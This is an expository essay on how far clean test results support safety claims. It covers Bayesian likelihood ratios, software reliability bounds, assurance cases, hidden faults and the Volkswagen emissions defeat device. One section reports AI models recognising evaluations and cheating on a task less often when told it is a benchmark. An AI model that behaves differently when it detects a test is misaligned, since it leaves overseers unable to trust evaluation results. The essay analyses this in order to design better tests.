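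Seventy-two undergraduates rated arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, newspaper archives and a train timetable. Arguments from missing evidence to a positive conclusion received a mean rating of 3.36 out of 10, well above zero. For the library, participants rated these arguments higher than arguments to a negative conclusion. They were more willing to infer that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as missing (6.16) than that it was missing because the catalogue didn't list it as on the shelf (4.0). The logical pattern alone does not determine whether such an argument is weak.

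The argument about ghosts is weak because ghosts were improbable to begin with and nobody has a reliable way to detect them. Some philosophers say instead that it fails because it shifts the burden of proof onto the sceptic. Hahn and colleagues think this names the problem without explaining it, since the believer would have met the burden if the lack of evidence against ghosts were a good reason to believe in them. Similarly, when a manufacturer challenges critics to find something wrong with a product, their failure supports its safety only to the extent that they would probably have found a fault if there had been one.

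## How strongly does a run of tests without a failure support a safety claim?

When critics repeat the same kind of trial many times, they can calculate how probable it was that they would find a fault. Suppose a fault makes a system fail in a proportion p of its uses, and that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of failure in another. The system passes one trial with probability 1 − p, two trials with probability (1 − p)², and n trials with probability

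(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with no fault always passes. The pairwise likelihood ratio for "no fault" against "a fault with failure rate p" is therefore

1 / (1 − p)ⁿ

In Sober's model of the fossil search, this corresponds to a detection probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the ratios are as follows.

| Failure rate if there is a fault | Probability of 3,000 passes | Ratio for "no fault" |
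|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00000000000008 | about 10¹³ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.050 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

The same 3,000 passes almost rule out a fault that causes a failure in one in a hundred uses, but they are only weak evidence against one that causes a failure in one in ten thousand. Whether the rarer failure matters depends on the product. Few people would worry about it in a vending machine, but a driver who brakes thirty times a day would have a brake failure about once a year.

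If "there is a fault" covers several failure rates, its likelihood is an average over those rates, and the lowest ones contribute most. Suppose an assessor gives equal weight to rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. After 3,000 passes, the likelihood ratio l for "no fault" is only 3.8, because the lowest rate contributes 94% of the average. Another 3,000 passes would raise l only to 5.4, because both batches would probably miss the same fault, as with the engineers' second campaign.

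### The rule of three

Testers often summarise a clean run by giving an upper bound on the failure rate. They look for the rate that would have left only a 5% chance of n passes, which means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n passes is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is 1 in 100 after 300 passes and 1 in 1,000 after 3,000. More tests lower the bound, but the evidence against a failure rate at the bound stays equally strong, with a likelihood ratio of about 20 for "no fault".

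Reading the bound as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires a prior. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability is 95%. But this prior gave a rate below 1 in 1,000 a probability of only 0.1%, so l for that claim is about 19,000. It is so high because the prior gave half of the probability to systems that fail more often than not, which almost any test would have exposed.

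Another assessor might divide the prior equally among the tenfold ranges of failure rates between one in a million and 1. This assessor's probability for the same claim rises from 50% to 99.75%, which gives a likelihood ratio l of about 400. The two assessors agree on the test results and the rule-of-three bound, but their likelihood ratios differ by a factor of almost fifty.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

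Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, put this lifetime at between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which implies a failure rate no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

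Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion from a prediction. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, they put the chance of another n hours without a failure at about 50%. This follows from the uniform prior, on which a system that has passed n trials will pass the next m with probability

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is just over one half. So to be even 50% confident that a system will survive a billion hours, we would need to test it for a billion hours without a failure, which is around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

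A 10,000-hour test campaign is feasible, but a system with a failure rate of one in a million per hour would complete it without a failure 99% of the time. That rate is a thousand times too high for an airliner, and a test without failures favours "no fault" over that rate by a factor of only 1.01.

Yet regulators certify airliners, and airliners have a good safety record, so regulators must be relying on something besides test hours. Bertolino and Strigini describe two extreme positions in the debate about critical software. On the "statistical" position, claims of reliability must rest on realistic testing or operation. On the "perfectionist" position, developers must give convincing indications that the software has no defects. People who hold these positions collect different evidence and even state their safety requirements in different terms.

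The great advantage of the perfectionist's claim is that it supports the same confidence however long the system is used. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, illustrate this with a system that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To be 99% sure that it will survive 100 demands, engineers need a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. For 10,000 demands, they need about 1 in a million. But if they are 99% sure that the system has no fault at all, they can be 99% sure that it will survive any number of demands.

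### Starting from confidence that there is no fault

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, combine the two positions in one formula. Let P be the probability that the software has no fault, and let p be its failure rate if it has one. It survives n demands with probability

P + (1 − P)(1 − p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but P stays the same. Testing helps with the second term by providing some assurance that a fault, if there is one, seldom causes a failure.

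To apply Bayes' theorem, the assessor would normally need a prior for every possible failure rate of faulty software, which few people could supply. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem because it needs only P from the assessor, and then uses whichever prior gives the most pessimistic prediction.

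Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the gloomiest prior puts all of the remaining probability, 1 − P, on a single failure rate q. After t demands without a failure, the probability of surviving f more is then

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(t+f)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^t]

If q were high, a fault would already have caused a failure, so the clean run would practically prove that the software had no fault. If q were tiny, a fault would hardly ever cause a failure. The prediction is worst for an intermediate q, where a fault had a good chance of going undetected in the tests and still has a good chance of causing a failure later.

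When the future period is as long as the past one, a little calculus gives the worst case exactly. It is

2√P / (1 + √P)

| Prior probability of no fault | Minimum probability of an equal period without failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.828 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 |
| 0.95 | 0.987 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 |

Strigini and Povyakalo consider a safety-critical system in a fleet of cars that has run for a year without a failure. If an assessor initially gave only a 0.5 probability that the system had no fault, the probability of another year without a failure is now above 80%. In another of their examples, the initial probability of no fault is 0.9, and a protection system has passed 1,000 tests. They put the probability that it survives all 100 demands expected in its lifetime at more than 95%, and the formula gives at least 99.6%.

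The tests matter less when the claim covers a longer period. Bloomfield and Rushby write that an assessor who is 95% confident that there is no critical fault, and then sees n hours without a failure, can expect another 10n hours without one. The worst-case probability of this is about 96.4%. But the assessor was entitled to a probability of 95% before the tests, so nearly all of the assurance came from the prior.

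Assessors can avoid this problem by predicting over a shorter period. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators first certifying an aircraft need confidence only in the first six months of operation by a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, the flights become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet will be larger. They call this "bootstrapping" and argue that it explains how certification already works in commercial aviation.

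### What the method assumes

The calculation assumes that there have been no failures, that the demands are independent, that the tests resemble real use, and that testers would recognise a failure. Zhao and colleagues observe that in extremely long test campaigns, doubts about how realistic the tests are and how well the results are checked may outweigh everything else.

Above all, someone must justify the value of P. Developers usually offer evidence about how they wrote and checked the software. The aviation guidelines DO-178C, for instance, set 71 objectives for the most critical software. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that data on how often such precautions produce fault-free software are not widely available. An assessor who chooses 0.95 over 0.5 for P may therefore have the least evidence for the judgment that matters most in the calculation.

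A single failure invalidates the argument, because the probability of no fault drops to zero. Since the assessor has stated no beliefs about the failure rates of faulty software, the worst case is then that the software fails almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, because when a supposedly faultless product fails, its operators usually withdraw it and look for the cause. This seems right for a reactor's protection system, but the fragility would be a serious drawback for a product that people expect to fail occasionally.

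The gloomiest prior also depends on the claim. For a prediction about the next few demands, it uses a moderate failure rate. For the claim that the software has no fault, it uses a rate so close to zero that tests would never reveal it, so l for the claim is barely above 1. Zhao and colleagues try to improve on this by also asking the assessor for the probability that the failure rate is above some level. If the assessor gives 0.9 to "no fault" and 0.02 to a rate above that level, even endless testing can raise the 0.9 only to 0.9/0.98, or about 0.918. Zhao and colleagues find such results too conservative to be of much practical interest, and invite assessors to say before the tests which of the remaining priors they find unbelievable.

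The uniform prior can be optimistic, though it looks pessimistic and some assessors might prefer it as a neutral choice. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show this in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Suppose an assessor wants a 99% probability that the software will handle the next 46 demands. With the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The most conservative prior with those probabilities requires 46,861 demands without a failure. The tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the uniform prior that few assessors could defend.

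Independence matters just as much. If 3,000 tests consist of 30 different tests run 100 times each, and repeating a test always gives the same result, the likelihood ratio for "no fault" against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is 1.03 instead of 20. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative results.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under some conservative priors, a longer run without a failure eventually lowers confidence that the software meets its target. This can happen because software whose successes come in long streaks can produce an unbroken run while still failing too often overall. An assessor who can't rule out such streaks may come to think they are the best explanation of a very long run. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian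 Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, given certain prior knowledge, assessors who doubt that the tests are independent can end up nearly as confident as those who assume independence. So it is worth finding out how the tests might be related before counting them.

### When the claim was already probable

Conservative Bayesian inference is most useful when P is high, which is also where the confirmation measures differ most. Suppose a product's developers give it a 0.99 probability of being safe, and it then passes tests with an l of 10. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2,300 trials without a failure would produce an l of that size. The odds of safety rise from 99 to 990, and the probability from 0.99 to about 0.999.

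| Number | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.999 | How probable is it now that the product is safe? |
| d | 0.009 | How much did the tests add to that probability? |
| r | 1.009 | By what factor did they multiply it? |
| l | 10 | How well do the tests separate safe products from unsafe ones? |
| Z | 0.90 | What share of the earlier doubt did they remove? |

The tests reduced the probability that the product is dangerous from 1% to about 0.1%, even though they provide almost no support for the safety claim as measured by d or r. If releasing a dangerous product would cost 500 million dollars, the expected loss from release fell from 5 million dollars to about half a million.

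To decide whether to release the product, the developers need the posterior and the costs. They should compare the remaining expected loss of half a million dollars with what they expect to gain from the release, and none of the four measures can replace that comparison. As in the dam example, d gives the fall in expected loss, here 4.5 million dollars. A regulator who doesn't share the developers' prior needs l. If the regulator had given the product an even chance of being safe, the same tests would raise that probability only to 0.91, and the remaining 9% might well be too much.

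Z gives a quick sense of how much doubt is left, but only to someone who knows how much there was at the start, since removing 90% of a large doubt could still leave too much. The measure r seems to have little use when applied to "the product is safe", because it can't exceed 1/0.99, or about 1.0101, even if the tests prove that the product is safe. Applied to "the product is dangerous", r is about 0.1, which reflects the tenfold fall in risk.

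### Confirmation measures in safety cases

Some engineers use these measures in practice. In many industries, a developer has to submit a safety case or assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, together with the evidence for it. Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing and assessing such cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out its main principles in *Assurance 2.0*. One is that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation, which they call the counterclaim, rather than merely fit the claim.

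Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a program's output is correct. Suppose the evidence that an oracle is sound is that it performed well on the previous version of the system. An assessor might call the oracle's soundness highly probable on this evidence, even though, if the requirements have since changed, an oracle that is wrong about the new ones could have performed just as well. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without further information, the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is zero and the evidence is worthless. This is too harsh by the risk principle, because a bad performance on the old version would surely have counted against the oracle. But considering the counterclaim does reveal a weakness in the evidence that the high posterior doesn't show.

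In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby use two measures in particular: the logarithm of r, which they call Keynes's measure, and the logarithm of l, which is Good's measure. They also write Keynes's measure as the logarithm of P(E|C)/P(E) for a claim C. The two versions are equal by Bayes' theorem, so an expert who gives different answers for them has made inconsistent judgments. Good's measure requires the expert to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, which Bloomfield and Rushby value because it forces people to consider the opposite point of view.

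They also use Keynes's measure to explain why safety cases need varied evidence. When a system has already passed many tests, another pass is expected, so it can't raise the probability much. Suppose the assessor who gave equal weight to three failure rates gave "no fault" a prior of 0.5. After 3,000 passes its probability is 0.79, and another 3,000 would raise it to 0.84. If the developers instead used static analysis, which examines the code without running it, a clean result would raise the probability from 0.79 to 0.95. This assumes that the analysis never raises a false alarm and would miss a fault one time in five, however rarely the fault causes failures.

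Experts who don't want to give exact probabilities can use words instead. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a "five-level" scale, although they list six values: certain (1), very confident (0.99), confident (0.9), neutral (0.5), surprised (0.1) and very surprised (0.01). If an expert goes from neutral to confident, Keynes's measure is the base-ten logarithm of 0.9/0.5, or 0.26. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm" and suggest looking at other measures as well.

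Bloomfield and Rushby know that the measures can rank cases differently, but they expect little trouble from this because assurance is concerned with strong confirmation, where they say all the measures are likely to agree. They say much the same about a longer list of measures, including d, in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). Their own scale can be used to check this. The last row of the table is the product with a prior of 0.99.

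| Change of opinion | Keynes | Good | d | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very surprised to surprised | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Surprised to neutral | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Neutral to confident | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Confident to very confident | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.009 | 0.90 |

Good's measure is about 1 in every row, so by that standard all five changes are about equally strong. By Keynes's measure, the first change is about 250 times as strong as the last, even though the first leaves the claim improbable and the last cuts the remaining risk tenfold. The two measures disagree about evidence that is far from weak.

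The remark holds for a single claim with a fixed prior. It fails when someone compares claims with different priors or applies the same threshold to all of them. If an assessor accepts only evidence that scores at least 0.26 on Keynes's measure, no claim with a prior above about 0.55 can qualify, even if the evidence proves it. Many claims in safety cases were probable from the start, and Bloomfield and Rushby's own account of aircraft certification relies on a prior of 95%.

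They do advise against making a numerical score a rigid criterion, and would rather have assessors think informally about prior beliefs and counterclaims. For that purpose, Good's measure is much better than Keynes's, because it depends directly on the counterclaim and isn't lower just because the claim was already probable.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and several researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in the final one from confidence in the rest. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these techniques for NASA. Most proposals included an example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, altered them, and found implausible results for nine of the twelve.

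In one case where safety depended on a complete list of hazards, Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90.0% to 86.4%. In other cases, a very weak claim had little visible effect among many strong ones. They concluded that such techniques for calculating confidence need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for releasing a critical system, and warned that decision-makers may trust a number too much because the calculation looks rigorous.

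Bloomfield and Rushby had used two simple rules. One multiplied together the confidence in each supporting claim, and the other added up the doubts. Both gave very low confidence in the final claim of any large argument, more or less regardless of its content. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), they drop these rules for general use. They still use Good's measure to weigh evidence, but once the assessor has accepted the evidence, they carry forward the posterior probability of the claim.

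The new report contains an example of why both numbers are needed. Bloomfield and Rushby model a program, its specification and a test oracle, using probabilities they admit they made up. A program that passes its tests is 99.5% likely to be correct, but it was already about 98.5% likely to be correct before the tests. A correct program passes 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33%, so l is only 3. When they also require a specification suited to testing, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time, and l rises to about 7.5. The posterior rises only to 99.85%, so someone who looked only at the posterior could easily miss the improvement.

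For combining claims, the new method has different formulas for different kinds of argument.

- If several kinds of evidence support the same claim independently, the assessor multiplies the doubts. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, the doubts are 5% and 10%, and the combined doubt is 0.5%.
- If the claims cover separate hazards, the assessor takes an average, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk.
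- If each claim depends on the success of the one before, the assessor multiplies the confidences. One example is a claim that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week, which requires detecting an attack (48%), revising the safety case (81%) and removing the system (56%). The result is about 22%.

The assessor then multiplies the result by their confidence that the argument is suitable, for instance that the list of hazards is complete. In one of the report's examples, three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 give a combined confidence of anything from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on how the claims are related and therefore which formula is used.

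Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that they calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument to be logically sound. Nobody would accept a list of hazards with a confidence of 0.01%, so the calculation would never take place. This answers the extreme examples, but it relies mostly on the people who judge soundness. It also doesn't supply the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for to show that the numbers are trustworthy.

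A further problem with the rule for independent evidence is that it counts the prior once per test, because each posterior already includes it. Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.9, and two independent tests each have a likelihood ratio of 2. Either test alone would raise the probability to about 0.947, leaving a doubt of 5.3%. The rule multiplies the two doubts to get 0.28%. But the two tests together multiply the odds by 4, from 9 to 36, so the correct doubt is 2.7%, almost ten times as much. Two worthless tests would each leave the probability at 0.9, and the rule would turn them into 99% confidence. An assessor who checked Good's measure first would reject the worthless tests, but would still give the weak ones too much credit. The assessor can avoid the error by multiplying the likelihood ratios and applying the prior only once.

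## What does a negative result show if the fault would not appear in the tests?

The engineers' tests were almost useless for distinguishing a safe system from one with the hidden fault, since either would very probably pass. The negative result nearly ruled out the detectable fault, so some of the probability previously assigned to that fault shifted to the hidden one.

| State of the system | Prior | After a negative result | After a failure |
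|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.60 | 0.845 | 0 |
| Detectable fault | 0.30 | 0.021 | 0.983 |
| Hidden fault | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.017 |

So the negative result incrementally confirms the hidden fault as well as safety, because the result had a probability of 0.95 given that fault and only 0.71 overall. For the hidden fault, d is 0.034, r is 1.34 and l is 1.39.

The same result favours safety over the hidden fault, but the pairwise ratio is only 1.05. It also lowered the engineers' total probability that the system is dangerous from 0.40 to 0.155. The hidden fault accounted for a quarter of that probability before the tests and 86% of it afterwards.

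### Ominous silence

This is consistent with the rule that a result and its absence can't both confirm the same hypothesis. A failure would have lowered the probability of the hidden fault from 0.10 to 0.017, because the detectable fault would have explained the failure much better. If the engineers had planned to treat a failure as a sign of the hidden fault too, they would have made the psychiatrist's mistake.

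Earl Warren came close to that mistake in February 1942, when he was attorney general of California. He told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign" of all. He took it to mean that a fifth column, a secret group of enemy sympathisers, was waiting to strike at a chosen moment.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of this could be right. Suppose the probability is 0.80 that there is no plot, 0.15 that there are disorganised saboteurs, and 0.05 that a disciplined group is lying in wait. The chance of a quiet winter is 1 if there is no plot, 0.2 with disorganised saboteurs and 0.9 with a disciplined group. After a quiet winter, the probability of a disciplined group rises slightly, from 0.050 to 0.051, but the probability of any plot at all falls from 0.20 to 0.086. The quiet is a reason to think that if there is a plot,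 it is a disciplined one. It can't be a reason for greater alarm overall unless sabotage would have been a reason for less alarm.

People who distrust a clean safety test should therefore say which danger they think the result is evidence for. Someone who already knows that there is a fault can reasonably conclude that it must be one the tests can't find. For everyone else, the result also makes it more probable that there is no fault.

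### Running the same tests again

Suppose the engineers now repeat the whole campaign twice, and the system passes both times. They assume that the results are independent given each specific state.

| Negative results so far | Safe | Detectable fault | Hidden fault | l of the latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.021 | 0.134 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.001 | 0.131 | 1.21 |
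| 3 | 0.875 | under 0.001 | 0.125 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.909 | under 0.001 | 0.091 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.944 | under 0.001 | 0.056 | 1.05 |

The likelihood ratio, l, falls to 1.21 for the second result because the remaining doubt is mostly about the hidden fault. From the third result onwards, the comparison is almost entirely between safety and the hidden fault, and l settles at 1/0.95.

The second result also lowers the probability of the hidden fault a little, although the first had raised it. With the detectable fault nearly ruled out, the engineers expected another pass with probability 0.973, and a pass was slightly less probable than that if the hidden fault was present. It takes eight clean campaigns to bring the probability of the hidden fault back down to its initial 0.10.

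Engineers would overestimate the probability of safety if they added the weights of evidence as though the second result counted as much as the first. The first result is worth 5.6 decibans, and adding another 5.6 for the second would put the probability at 0.952. Together the two results are worth only 6.4 decibans, which gives a probability of 0.868. Reaching 0.95 would take 23 clean campaigns.

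The results are independent given each fault, but that does not make them independent given "not safe". An unsafe system has a 27.5% chance of passing the first campaign, but one that has already passed once has an 83% chance of passing again, because the first pass strongly suggests that its fault is of the hidden kind. Modularity therefore doesn't apply. The likelihood ratio remains consistent. For the two results together it is 1/0.2275, or about 4.4, which is 3.64 for the first pass times 1.21 for the second given the first.

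### The ceiling

At least the hidden fault in this example sometimes causes a failure, so a patient team could eventually rule it out. Now suppose that it never shows in the tests at all. Its likelihood is then 1, the same as for a safe system, and repeated campaigns can only remove the detectable fault. The probability of safety approaches

P(S) / [P(S) + P(H)] = 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.857

and never passes it. Two campaigns are enough to reach 0.856, and the next thousand would add about a tenth of a percentage point between them. The odds of safety against the hidden fault were 6 to 1 before anyone ran a test, and they stay at 6 to 1 for ever. However long the test report, the last 14% of doubt comes entirely from what the engineers believed at the start.

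The combined likelihood ratio for safety is capped too, at 4, which is 1 divided by the hidden fault's original share of the probability of "not safe".

Making the tests harder doesn't necessarily help much. Suppose that, in the original example, the engineers cut the miss rate for the detectable fault fiftyfold, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. A first negative result would then raise the probability of safety to 0.863 instead of 0.845. The gain is less than two percentage points because the hidden fault would still pass the tests 95% of the time.

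### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a fault that the official emissions test was almost bound to miss. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software to detect when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The software turned the full emissions controls on during the test and made them less effective in all normal driving. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as it allowed.

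The EPA issued its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015, for 2.0-litre cars of model years 2009 to 2015. On 2 November it issued another for certain 3.0-litre vehicles, which emitted up to nine times the permitted level. Later that month, Volkswagen officials told the agency that the software had been in all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009. The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of 2.8 billion dollars.

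For a regulator in 2012, a laboratory pass was good evidence against an ordinary defect, such as a faulty catalyst, but no evidence against software designed to pass the test. It might even have been weak evidence *for* such software. If, for example, cars without the software pass 98% of the time, because a few leave the factory slightly out of tune, and cars with it pass 99.5% of the time, then each pass favours the software by a factor of only 1.015, but a hundred independent passes favour it by about 4.6. When a fault is designed to pass, more passes can therefore lower the probability that the product is free of it. This could not happen in the engineers' case, because their safe systems always pass.

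The regulators found the software because researchers measured the cars' emissions in use rather than in the tests. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, it was in 2014 that a West Virginia University team and its partner, the International Council on Clean Transportation, called these emissions into question. Emissions were high both in older models and in newer ones with a different exhaust treatment system, which makes a breakdown in one type of equipment a less likely explanation.

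### AI models that recognise evaluations

Many AI models can now tell, with some reliability, when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models distinguish records of tests from records of real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest scored highest. Models also consider unprompted whether they are being tested. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research reports that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples, and in 51% at its highest effort level. These figures are probably underestimates, since Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model does not always say so when it recognises a test.

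Developers and evaluators accept that a reassuring result is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not "substantial evidence" about its alignment either way, given the high rates of recognition and the short time available. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests of its Claude Haiku 4.5 model because the model often recognised them and the company didn't trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison 2025). But recognition doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. The gap was between 10 and 37 percentage points across six models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*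 (2026). So a developer can't correct for recognition just by discounting every good result.

Some people also distrust results that improve too neatly. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in Transformer, a publication about AI, was not encouraged when several kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate in an earlier model to about zero in Astra, because this looked to him like "papering over specific problems". His position is consistent as long as some other result, such as a partial fall across many kinds of misbehaviour, would have encouraged him more. The engineers' example shows why the worry is reasonable. Suppose their system fails the first campaign, they patch it, and it passes the second. If half of all patches cure the fault, and the other half only make it as hard to find as the hidden fault, the probability that the patched system is safe is about 0.51, compared with 0.845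 for a system that passed at the first attempt.

### Tests that can tell the difference

To get past the ceiling, the engineers need a test on which a safe system and one with the hidden fault would probably behave differently. It doesn't have to be a harder test, or one that safe systems always pass. Suppose they find one that a safe system passes with a probability of 0.95 and a system with either fault passes with a probability of 0.2. The pairwise ratio for safety against the hidden fault is then

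0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75

They run the test after the first campaign, when the probability of safety is 0.845 and the odds are about 5.45. If the system passes, the odds rise to 25.9 and the probability to 0.963. It would have taken another 28 clean runs in the old campaign to raise the probability that far.

| What the engineers do after the first negative result | Probability of safety if the system passes | Probability of safety if it fails |
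|---|---|---|
| Repeat the old campaign | 0.868 | 0 |
| Run the new test | 0.963 | 0.254 |

Both faults have the same chance of passing, so l is also 4.75 no matter how the engineers divide their doubt between them. The engineers and the regulator disagreed about the first campaign because they weighted the faults differently, but they would agree about this one.

One drawback of the new test is that a safe system fails it one time in twenty. The engineers now face a 17% chance of a failure, compared with under 3% if they repeat the old campaign. A failure would cut the probability that the system is safe to about a quarter and raise the probability of the hidden fault to 0.64. A developer who mainly wants another clean result for the file therefore has good reason to prefer the old tests. A regulator should ask, before the tests begin, how likely the developer thought a failure was and which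 faults would have caused one.

In the Volkswagen case, the discriminating test was to measure a car's emissions when its software could not detect a test. A clean car may emit somewhat more on a steep road than in the laboratory, so a small excess would have proved little. But emissions of 40 times the standard are very hard to explain if the controls are working as they did in the laboratory. A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its checks on manufacturers.

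When a fault depends on recognising the test, another approach is to keep the task the same and change how easily it can be recognised as a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on two of Anthropic's AI models and called the results very tentative. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Someone who saw only the 7% rate would have had a much better opinion of Fable 5.2 than someone who also saw the 34%.

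If the system passes the new test, the engineers may want to repeat it. A second pass will also have a likelihood ratio of 4.75 only if, for any given fault, the results of the two runs are independent. If some fixed feature of the test made it miss a hidden fault once, it will miss that fault every time. The remaining doubt then concerns a narrower group of faults, as it did after the first campaign, and the engineers need another kind of test.

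### How much weight does a hidden fault deserve?

The ceiling on the probability of safety depends on the prior of the hidden fault relative to that of safety, and tests that a system with the hidden fault would always pass can't settle how those priors compare. If safety has a prior of 0.6, the hidden fault has a prior of h, and the detectable fault takes up the rest, the old campaign could not raise the probability of safety above 0.6/(0.6 + h).

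| Prior of a fault that never shows | Highest possible probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 0.857 |
| 0.05 | 0.923 |
| 0.01 | 0.984 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 |

How seriously to take an unlikely hidden fault depends partly on how much confidence the decision requires. A prior of 0.001 for the fault makes no practical difference if the engineers need to be 95% sure, but it is too high if they need to be 99.9% sure. The prior would then have to be below about 0.0006.

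A natural objection is that anyone can invent a rival hypothesis like this for any claim. For example, the brakes of a certain car might work in every test and then fail on the first Tuesday after the car turns three. No laboratory test on a new car will count against this hypothesis, so by the argument above, it limits how confident anyone can be in any brakes. If critics can always do this, no test result will ever satisfy them, and a manufacturer might fairly ask why it should test at all.

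Part of the answer, as with other invented rivals, is that the hypothesis that the brakes will fail on one particular date has a low prior. The brakes might fail on any of countless equally arbitrary dates, and these dates must share the probability that the brakes fail on some arbitrary date. But even if each fault in a large family is extremely improbable, the family as a whole may not be. Nobody in 2012 could have guessed the exact code in a Volkswagen, but it was plausible that some manufacturer had found a way to cheat on the emissions test.

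A fault that made no difference to anything would never hurt anyone, so a dangerous fault must make some event more probable than it would be in a safe system, though perhaps only in real use. The hypothesis that the system has such a fault therefore differs from its rival in at least one prediction, unlike the hypothesis of Sober's demon. Calling a fault "untestable" usually means that nobody has run the right test yet, or that the test would be too expensive or too dangerous. These are serious difficulties, but a critic can still specify the conditions in which the fault would show.

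Critics may reply to each new test by saying that the fault would pass that one as well, but they can draw only on the probability they originally gave to such elusive faults. Suppose a critic split the hidden fault's original probability of 0.10, giving 0.08 to faults that the new test usually exposes and 0.02 to faults that are as hard to find with the new test as with the old. After one negative result on each test, the probability of safety is 0.940. This is less than 0.963, so the objection has some force. But the critic can't now move the whole 0.10 to the more elusive faults, because most of it belonged to a hypothesis that the new result has made much less probable. Even if the more elusive faults never showed in either test, the ceiling would have risen from 0.857 to 0.968.

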